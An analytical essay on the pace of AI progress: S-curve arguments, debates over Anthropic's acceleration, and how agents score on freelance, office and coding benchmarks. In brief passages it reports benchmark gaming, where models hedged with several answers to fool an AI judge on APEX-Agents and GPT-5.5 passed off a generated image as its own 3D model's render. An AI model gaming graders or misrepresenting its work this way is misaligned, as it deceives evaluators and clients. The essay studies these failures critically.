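Progress depends more on rising budgets on some benchmarks than on others. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, though they had few results for SWE-bench Verified. On AIME, a model with a budget of $0.10 scored about the same as a $1.00 model from three months before. This matters for Ord's argument because his estimate is based on AIME. The gains may have come from longer reasoning, as he says, but cheaper tokens soon let users buy that reasoning for the same money.

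For most buyers, a high price at the frontier delays adoption. If an AI can first do a job at ten times the human cost, a 13-fold annual fall in price makes it competitive in about 11 months. At the threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better methods, it would take about two years. Benchmark prices probably fall faster than the full cost of finished work, which also includes retries, checking and a person's approval. A laboratory that wants its newest model to help build the next one has to pay the frontier price rather than wait, but by Woodruff's figures that price was still a small fraction of an engineer's wage.

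## Whether one method running out means progress is slowing

Even if Ord is right that the easy gains from RL are ending, overall progress could keep its pace if another method takes over in time. People who make this argument often picture progress as a stack of S-curves. Each scaling paradigm, or way of turning more computation into more capability, starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off. Overall capability keeps rising as long as a new curve is already climbing when the last one flattens.

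*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses airspeed records as an example. Engineers improved propeller aircraft until they reached their limits, then moved on to turbojets, and so on through three or four technologies. The last one topped out at about 3,500 km/h. There wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop a successor, so the record still stands.

### A worked example

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function

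f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, k is the steepness and m is the midpoint, the moment when the curve reaches half its ceiling and climbs fastest. Suppose each method is eventually worth 20 points on some index of capability, with a steepness of 2 per year. One curve then rises from 2.4 points a year before its midpoint to 17.6 points a year after it. Its top speed is K × k / 4, or 10 points a year.

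If a new curve reaches its midpoint every two years, the sum of the curves rises in nearly a straight line, even though each curve levels off. At each midpoint, the current curve adds 10 points a year and its two neighbors add about 0.7 each, for a total of about 11.4. Halfway between two midpoints, the old and new curves each add about 4.2, and the more distant ones bring the total to 8.6.

The table compares this with what happens if no new curve begins.

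| Time since the last midpoint | Points a year if new curves follow | Points a year if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| 6 months | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| 1 year | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 18 months | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 11.4 | 0.7 |

Showing that one method is levelling off doesn't show that progress is slowing, because in the middle column some method is always levelling off. Past handovers are also little evidence that growth will continue, because the two cases look almost the same up to the last midpoint, however many handovers came before. Even a year after that midpoint, when growth has fallen to half of what it would have been, the total is only about 2.4 points lower, which is about as large as the uncertainty on a single new model's ECI score.

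The next method can also take over late. If it reached its midpoint after three years instead of two, growth would drop below 4 points a year in the meantime and then recover, so even a real slowdown might be temporary.

A curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate early. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly the exponential K e^(−km) × e^(kt). Early data can determine the product K e^(−km) but not the ceiling K and midpoint m separately, so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint fits just as well. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 200 and a midpoint about 14 months later differs from the 20-point curve by less than 2% two years before the 20-point curve's midpoint, and by 12% a year before it. At that midpoint, the 20-point curve is at 10 points and the other is at 18. With noisy scores, nobody could tell them apart until growth had visibly begun to slow.

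Even a well-measured curve describes only one method. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that raising a code-writing model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of its programs from about 65% to 75%. On the same curve, a billion-dollar version would reach about 80% and a trillion-dollar version only 90%. The record pass rates were already above those figures because people had found better ways to use existing models.

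The airspeed essay recommends Lindy's Law for someone who doesn't understand the process at all. This is the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If the scaling era began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the chance that it ends within two more is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. The faster trend that began around April 2024 was about 2.6 years old by December 2026, and the same formula gives it a 43% chance of ending within two years.

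### Pre-training, reasoning and agents

The history of language models loosely fits the stacked picture. Until about 2024, most gains came from larger pre-training runs. GPT-4.5 increased pre-training compute roughly tenfold again, but OpenAI quietly retired it, and Ord describes in an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative how laboratories then turned to RL. Progress sped up around the time of this shift. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The earlier ECI scores are quite uncertain, especially those from before 2023.

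Some writers count agents as the next S-curve. Engineering Prompts' *Training, Reasoning, Coordination* treats the coordination of several models and tools as a third curve, after training and reasoning. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the improvement in coding agents to November 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had existed for nine months, but Willison had to correct it too often for it to save much time. With Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, it usually got his everyday problems right.

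This was a large change in usefulness, but not necessarily in the pace of progress. A tool can improve steadily and still become worth using suddenly, when it goes from often wrong to usually right. Epoch AI's list of record ECI scores shows no break at that point. The best public score was 147.5 on June 10, 2025, 155.1 on December 11 and 162.5 on June 9, 2026, a rise of 7.6 points in the first six months and 7.4 in the next six. Much of agents' skill also comes from RL, so they may be a later part of the same curve rather than a new one.

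Pre-training fits a logistic curve worst of all. A logistic curve that has flattened stays flat, but OpenAI's pre-training loss barely moved for years and then fell several times faster from early 2026. According to gw, OpenAI had trouble with pre-training and then fixed it. The timing is consistent with this, since five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. A flat stretch may therefore mean only that one company is having trouble with the method.

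Future shifts from one method to the next could be quicker than earlier ones. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that ChatGPT came five years after the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but that developers spent most of that time scaling up. A laboratory that found a new method in 2030 could give it an enormous amount of computing power almost at once. This would shorten the time between finding a method and scaling it up, but someone would still have to find the method first.

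### Whether Anthropic's speed-up was late reinforcement learning

The stacked picture could also explain Anthropic's recent acceleration without a feedback loop. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist split the ECI trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast, overtook everyone else's, and so set the record for the whole industry. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, and its trend was fairly straight before and after. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so it was still slightly faster after both had, and it caught up.

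If two causes had each doubled the pace of the whole industry, the best ECI scores would have gone from rising 8 points a year to 16 and then to 32. They were still rising by about 15 points a year in the year to June 2026. The pace doubled once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic, about a year apart. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, since agents in 2024 weren't good enough to help much. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving later.

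Matheus Popst doubts that AI sped up any laboratory researcher before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came out at least 18 months after the ECI trend turned upward. He thinks the acceleration may be temporary, because laboratories were expanding expensive methods from a very low base.

METR's best reply is that Anthropic showed it internal figures on pre-training, RL and the training compute used in each area, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. A late expansion of RL should have been visible in those figures, and METR still guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the evidence. At least one Anthropic researcher disagreed. dprkay points out that in the interviews, "Researcher L" favored a non-AI factor, which Anthropic also redacted.

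METR accepts that non-AI factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, but the two sides disagree about why the pace has stayed high since. Cotra credits AI on theoretical grounds, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company whose human staff grows at the old rate needs more and more help from AI to maintain the new pace. That is reasonable in principle, but OpenAI's earlier speed-up is a counterexample. The industry's best scores kept to their faster trend for about a year and a half before Willison found coding agents reliable. A new method can evidently sustain a faster pace for that long without much help from AI, and Anthropic's speed-up had lasted only about a year.

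The late-RL explanation has a timing problem of its own. Anthropic released the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about eight months before its trend sped up. Its Sonnet models had also been gaining AECI points with no improvement in pre-training loss, so later stages of training were already contributing to the older, slower trend. For nostalgebraist to be right, the increase in RL that mattered must have come well after Anthropic first used the method. That is possible, since the first reasoning models used very little RL, but the public data don't show when Anthropic scaled it up.

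Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace at one company, something similar should show up at the other. OpenAI's figures show that use of coding tools and tokens was about ten times its July level and code per contributor about eight times, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. This is a fair but weak reason for doubt, since researchers may be running larger or better-chosen experiments.

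There is a further candidate besides RL and AI assistance. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but laboratories also use computing power to test ideas. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has every reason to give them more of it. The post uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

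Suppose AI makes the researchers' labor four times as productive and the company quadruples its compute for experiments. The labor gain multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.1 and the extra compute multiplies it by about 1.9, so progress becomes about four times as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

The part of the speed-up that comes from extra compute lasts only while somebody pays for that compute, so the skeptics' premise about growing inputs fully applies to it. AI could still be credited indirectly, since its help makes the extra compute worth buying. The estimate also depends on a guess that Anthropic did what it had reason to do.

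On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation is about as good as METR's for the start of the speed-up and somewhat worse for its continuation, mainly because METR saw the internal figures. If Anthropic's line keeps getting steeper, a one-off gain from RL can't explain it. But a straight line wouldn't settle the question, because RL might be the whole cause, or AI might be helping just enough to offset harder research.

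### A jump or a steeper slope

A similar question applies to Anthropic's larger Mythos models on the AECI chart. A larger model can score higher immediately without making the next improvement arrive sooner. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd accepted that AI was making researchers more productive but thought the effect was probably too small to explain Mythos.

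The table shows three possible readings, with rounded figures. In each, the old trend was 15 points a year, and the gain in the first year after the change was 29 points.

| Reading | Jump | Later slope, points a year | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 14 | 15 | 29 | 44 |
| Jump and steeper slope | 4.5 | 24.5 | 29 | 53.5 |
| Steeper slope only | 0 | 29 | 29 | 58 |

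If the change was only a one-time jump, that jump would have to equal almost a year of earlier progress, and scores should then rise at their old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving faster than that, which is the main evidence against this reading. The other two readings are much harder to tell apart, because they differ by only 4.5 points after two years and Anthropic's trend changed only one year ago.

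dprkay favors the mixed reading, in which the later slope is 1.63 times the old one if it starts with Mythos itself. But a better model takes time to affect research, because researchers have to learn to use it and then train something with what they find. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview makes the slope 1.69 times the old one.

The smaller Opus models complicate this because, taken alone, they have been improving by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Both rates can't continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic is training Opus on Mythos's outputs, which would let Opus catch up quickly and then slow down. This can be only part of the explanation, since Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line.

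METR's finding that growth in training compute didn't speed up may not rule out a jump caused by model size. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview could have been on the long-run trend for training compute while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell well below it. Releasing models of uneven size in that order would put a jump in the chart even if compute had grown steadily.

dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. If so, the slope is still rising, and a series of ever-steeper lines is what a feedback loop should produce. But dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected to see.

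### The forecast that growth would slow

*METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026, on much the same reasoning as Popst's, that horizon growth would fall back towards its older pace in 2026 or 2027. On this view, the fast period would still leave a lasting gain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7, horizons are about ten times longer than they would have been, a gain equal to roughly two years of progress at the old rate.

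METR's time-horizon estimates aren't yet enough to tell whether the slowdown came. From Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours in November 2025, the fast trend would reach about 12 hours by early April 2026 and the slow trend about 7.5. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, announced that month, was at least 16 hours. By June the fast trend would reach 19 hours and the slow trend just under 10, and GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours. Mythos Preview is the better guide to the frontier, which slightly favors the fast trend, but the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 alone is wide enough to fit either trend.

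The ECI is more informative, and its record scores rose as fast in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's internal scores rose even faster, so the 2026 part of the forecast looks wrong so far. Other forecasters changed their minds during the year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author describes going from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting decidedly faster progress. One surprise was that models' time horizons were about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite, when the author had expected them to be about 4 times longer.

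The forecast's reasoning may have been better than its timing. dprkay thinks RL already takes such a large share of training compute that laboratories may be unable to double that share again. Better RL environments, the practice tasks and scoring software that developers train models on, could still produce more progress from the same compute. But in 2025 Redwood Research doubted that they would push progress above its trend, because steady improvements in environments had already helped produce that trend.

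The forecast left out a revival of pre-training, which began in early 2026, just when it predicted that gains from RL would become expensive. A slowdown in 2027 is still possible. If gw is right that OpenAI's revival used up two years of stored research and spare computing power, part of that boost can't be repeated.

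## How AI agents do on real freelance and office work

Most of the evidence that progress has sped up comes from mathematics and programming. Skeptics assume that these gains carry over only partly to real work. To test that, an agent has to do a job that somebody once paid for, and a person has to judge whether the result is good enough. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes close to this. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the index's projects to a professional standard, and by July 2026 the best result had risen to 15.8%.

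### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 in total. The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. Together they took professionals over 6,000 hours. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to about 29 hours and $600.

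The agent gets the client's brief and input files and must hand in finished work without asking the client anything. For each project, three human judges compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

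The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is weak evidence of reliable judging when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each project. The researchers rechecked every success before calculating how much money the agents could save, but they would have missed any good work that the judges had wrongly failed.

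The choice of projects affects the scores too. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, which would probably be hard for agents. They also left out back-end programming because judges can't readily inspect it in a web viewer, though it would probably be easier for agents. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that this tilts the index towards multimedia work, where AI models are generally weaker than they are with text.

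The table gives the main steps in the record. The number of projects follows from the percentages.

| Agent | Score known by | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | about 38 |

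Press reports put Fable 5's score at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%. The 15.8% figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

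The rise from 2.5% for Manus to 4.17% for Opus 4.6 could be luck, because both scores are based on very few successes. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% range would be about 1% to 5% for Manus and 2% to 7.5% for Opus 4.6. Fable 5's range, roughly 12% to 21%, does not overlap with either.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) looked flat for a while. On June 16, 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) presented the RLI as a new benchmark and quoted Scale AI's Udari Madhushani Sehwag as saying that after six months "we are still seeing less than 5%". That was true of the agents on the leaderboard, but it was out of date within three weeks. Scores on a test that relies on human judges can stay flat for months simply because nobody has scored a newer model. The current scores may also lag, since the newest model on the leaderboard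 in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is still Fable 5, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

### Better models or a better setup

Some of the rise came from improvements the researchers made to the agents' working conditions, rather than from better models. According to Scale Labs, the original agents had a budget of $30 per project. Brand and Burnham add that the agents had only an hour to work and little relevant software installed. The researchers had fixed some of these limitations by the time they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 3.75%.

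For the July results, the Center for AI Safety ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It gave each a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip when the task needed one. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

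All of this changed at about the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each part contributed. The sixfold rise splits roughly into a 1.7-fold increase from Manus to Opus 4.6, a twofold increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and a 1.9-fold increase from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. The first two steps each combined a new model with a new setup. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same scaffold, and the Center chose budgets that most projects would not exhaust, so a better model probably explains most of the final step.

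Results from another test suggest that the setup can greatly affect scores. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, which covers professional tasks from 55 industries, GPT-5.4 passed 11.8% in one scaffold and 20.5% in another. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate ranged from 13.5% to 21.1% across five scaffolds. If scaffolds had a similar effect on the RLI, the July setup could account for much of the doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, but not the whole sixfold rise.

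This weakens both the skeptics' early evidence and the reply to it. The 2.5% figure understated what the models of 2025 could do, partly because the testing was poor. Part of the later jump therefore came from installing software that corrected the underestimate, and developers can't get that gain twice. Rerunning an older model such as Opus 4.6 in the July setup would show how much of the jump came from the setup and how much from better models.

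Higher budgets also make agents less economical than they appear from the automation rate alone. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, while humans charged roughly $600 per project on average. Actual spending was presumably lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to check which projects had succeeded.

### How projects fail, and why an AI judge misses it

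Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. Mazeika and colleagues examined about 400 evaluations and found that 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files, 35.7% were incomplete, and 45.6% were of poor quality, the most common problem. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and pictures of one house that didn't match from one angle to the next. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

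The researchers thought many failures came from agents being unable to check their own work, especially when it was visual or interactive. The critic agent in the July setup addresses this problem, so it may have removed some of the cruder mistakes. The failures the Center for AI Safety showed in July were harder to spot. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but its rounded prongs looked unprofessional up close.

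In another project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model. It then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from that model and would have fooled a judge who looked only at the picture.

The Center found that an AI judge often makes this kind of mistake. It built an agent to open the files and decide whether a client would accept them, then adjusted the pass mark until the agent passed 3.3% of the projects from four earlier systems, the same share that people had passed. With that pass mark, the agent passed far more projects from two newer models than people had: 17.9% compared with 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% compared with 8.33% for Opus 4.8.

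The AI judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The Center attributes the inflated scores to AI agents' poor use of professional software, which they need both to do the work and to judge it properly.

This distorts the measured pace of progress as well as the level. According to the AI judge, the rate rose from about 3% for the earlier systems to 18.8% for Opus 4.8, a sixfold improvement, but according to the human judges the improvement was 2.5-fold. An AI judge that was accurate for last year's models can therefore make progress look much faster than it was, because some of the newer models' work looks right but isn't.

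### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. METR's time horizon, by contrast, is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Agents still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

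The chart has too few successes in each group to rule out a modest decline. The freelancers also reported their own hours, although Brand and Burnham point out that these hours match the prices fairly well. But a steep fall like the one METR finds on software tasks should still have been visible.

The finding counts against the idea that agents fail at real projects mainly because the projects are long. It also makes it harder to predict the automation of whole jobs from time horizons. If projects are hard for reasons other than length, a model whose time horizon doubles on software tasks may be no better at transcribing music. The Center decided not to calculate a time horizon for the RLI and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

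### Tests of office work

Agents have done far better on some tests of office work. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Experts wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer as an account manager at a medical equipment company. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the usual score is the share of tasks on which the AI wins or ties.

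Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest initial score on GDPval, at 47.6%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI then published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

The latest scores may be too high because models have become too familiar with the public tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on the public GDPval tasks but 75.8% on 132 new ones that Mercor's experts wrote. However, the new tasks may be harder. Mercor also sells training and test data, so it benefits if people distrust public tests. These figures can't be used to extend OpenAI's series, because Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* specifies an AI judge and an average score instead of human comparisons.

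Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals spent five to ten days building each of 33 simulated projects, with files and software, and then wrote 480 tasks that draw on them. A task takes a professional about two hours, and an AI judge marks the agent's work against an expert's list of requirements. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks when the test came out in January 2026, and 30% in February.

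In July, Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers at once. The judge checked only whether the right answer appeared, so a model that offered three valuations of a company could pass if one was correct. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*) rewrote the tasks so that each had one clear answer and trained the judge to give no credit for hedging. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 68.6% of the tasks on the first attempt.

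The rise from 24% probably reflects a large real improvement, but part of it comes from the clearer tasks, which raised scores overall. Mercor's November leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%. This may be an average that includes partial credit, in which case it isn't comparable with the 68.6%.

Scores on other tests of business work vary widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 69% on a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier. On a set of 1,749 legal tasks from the company Harvey, the best score that Mercor lists is 27.4%. The best results Snorkel AI reports are 30.5% for insurance underwriting and 15.8% for building financial models in spreadsheets. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the tasks in the first version, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% of those in a revised version.

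### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 30% on APEX-Agents, even though GDPval tasks took people more than three times as long, so task length is not the main reason scores differ. Brand and Burnham describe differences that seem more important. A GDPval task comes with only the files it needs, and the output is usually text or an Office document. An APEX-Agents task comes with a messy collection of files, many of them irrelevant, and the benchmark's writers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI models. RLI projects come with tidy files but mostly require visual or audio work in specialized software.

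The pass mark also differs. GDPval's judges choose the better of two pieces of work, so an AI can win if the professional's version was mediocre. RLI's judges ask whether a client would accept the whole delivery, so one wrong dimension can make an otherwise good design fail. Stricter grading can lower scores considerably. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 fully completed 38.2% of the tasks but averaged 63.2% on the same tasks with partial credit.

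Even the ranking of models can change between benchmarks. Fable 5 succeeded on nearly twice as many RLI projects as Opus 4.8 but scored slightly lower on Agents' Last Exam, 25.7% against 27%. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may have served a weaker version of Fable 5 during that test. Still, scores for "real work" vary too much for a single number to summarize them, and writers can easily find a high or low one to cite.

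None of these tests covers a whole job. OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval gives a model one attempt, with no chance to build context or improve a draft after feedback. Brand and Burnham expect that a model with top scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI would change office work much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking rather than being replaced.

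### Most projects fail, but far fewer than before

Skeptics are right that AI agents still perform poorly on this work. Fable 5 failed on about 84% of projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), and the Center for AI Safety acknowledges that no client would have accepted any of the three Fable 5 deliverables it chose to display. Newer models still fall short on some work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two with the highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

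The usual reply is that the RLI's best score grew about sixfold in under nine months. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark treats the July results as a sign of rising automation. The growth is a good answer to anyone who takes the low scores as proof of stagnation. But the multiple is high largely because the starting score was low, as a comparison with GDPval shows.

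| Test | First best score | Latest comparable score | Gain in points | Multiple | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 2.5% | 15.8% | 13.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| GDPval | 47.6% | 84.9% | 37.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Both rises took less than a year. The RLI score improved far more than the GDPval score in multiples, but far less in percentage points. They improved by about the same amount in log-odds, the scale behind both the ECI and METR's curve. Another sixfold rise would take the RLI's best score to almost 100%, so its growth in multiples has to slow even if agents keep improving quickly.

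These results are evidence against a slowdown in progress on the RLI, but they don't settle whether progress is speeding up. The best score gained about 0.5 in log-odds between October and February and about 1.5 between February and July. However, the first gain is small enough to be noise, and the second includes the effect of the new setup.

The index is more relevant to freelancers than to the idea of an intelligence explosion, because an agent that is poor at designing rings may still be useful in AI research. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelancers' services is already shifting. But an automation rate measures what agents can deliver when they have a complete brief and all the files, and much of a freelancer's job is getting those from the client.

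## Benchmark scores compared with results inside AI companies

The Remote Labor Index covers little AI research, the work that would matter in an intelligence explosion. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI does tasks inside their companies, and Ramez Naam used them to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly wrong. He calculates that the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Benchmarks overstate how useful AI is for such work, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how he measured it, and the evidence that it is widening is weak.

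### Why a benchmark can overstate usefulness

A benchmark can be easier than the real work it is drawn from. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug fixes, most of them simple, from twelve popular Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and a copy of the code, and automated tests then check whether the bug is gone.

Employees rarely get problems as clearly defined as those in benchmarks. They have to work out what a request means, follow the project's conventions and avoid breaking things that no test covers. Automatic tests miss most of this. Reinforcement learning also gives models far more practice at passing tests than at satisfying a colleague. And because the projects used in the benchmarks are public, the fixes may be in a model's training text.

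Some benchmark errors make scores too low. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a correct solution that uses a different approach.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed some of the submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. The code often did its main job but included too few tests, was poorly formatted or had other quality problems.

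METR ran a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, from three SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest from September 2025, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

The maintainers approved only 68% of those human changes, so METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests, and the approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Some rejections were about style, but in other cases the code broke something else or didn't fix the bug. Overly strict tests were a much smaller problem. In a side check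 of 27 bugs, METR found one for which a valid fix had failed the tests.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

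The horizons are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The difference in level is large enough to be reliable anyway, but the difference in pace is not. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.

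The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study therefore shows that test scores are a poor guide to how much usable code an agent delivers, but it doesn't show that the agents were incapable of delivering it.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

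OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) has the most detailed figures on work inside an AI company. OpenAI estimated how often coding agents finish research tasks without human intervention, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
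|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown. But the figures cover only two dates, so they can't show whether progress was accelerating.

Success rates varied widely around this average, depending on the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models and serving them to users. That code has to fit into a large existing system, so it is probably closer to what METR's maintainers were judging. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

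Requiring agents to finish tasks without help is a stricter standard than counting every task they finish. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* covers an earlier OpenAI report, from September, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so agents succeeded more than twice as often overall as they did without help. Employees also ask questions in the middle of a job, and that wouldn't usually count as failure. However, The Rundown AI notes that the September success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make the rates look better or worse than they were.

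Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. By Naam's ratios, the internal-use data he takes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card imply that Google's AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person only about nine minutes.

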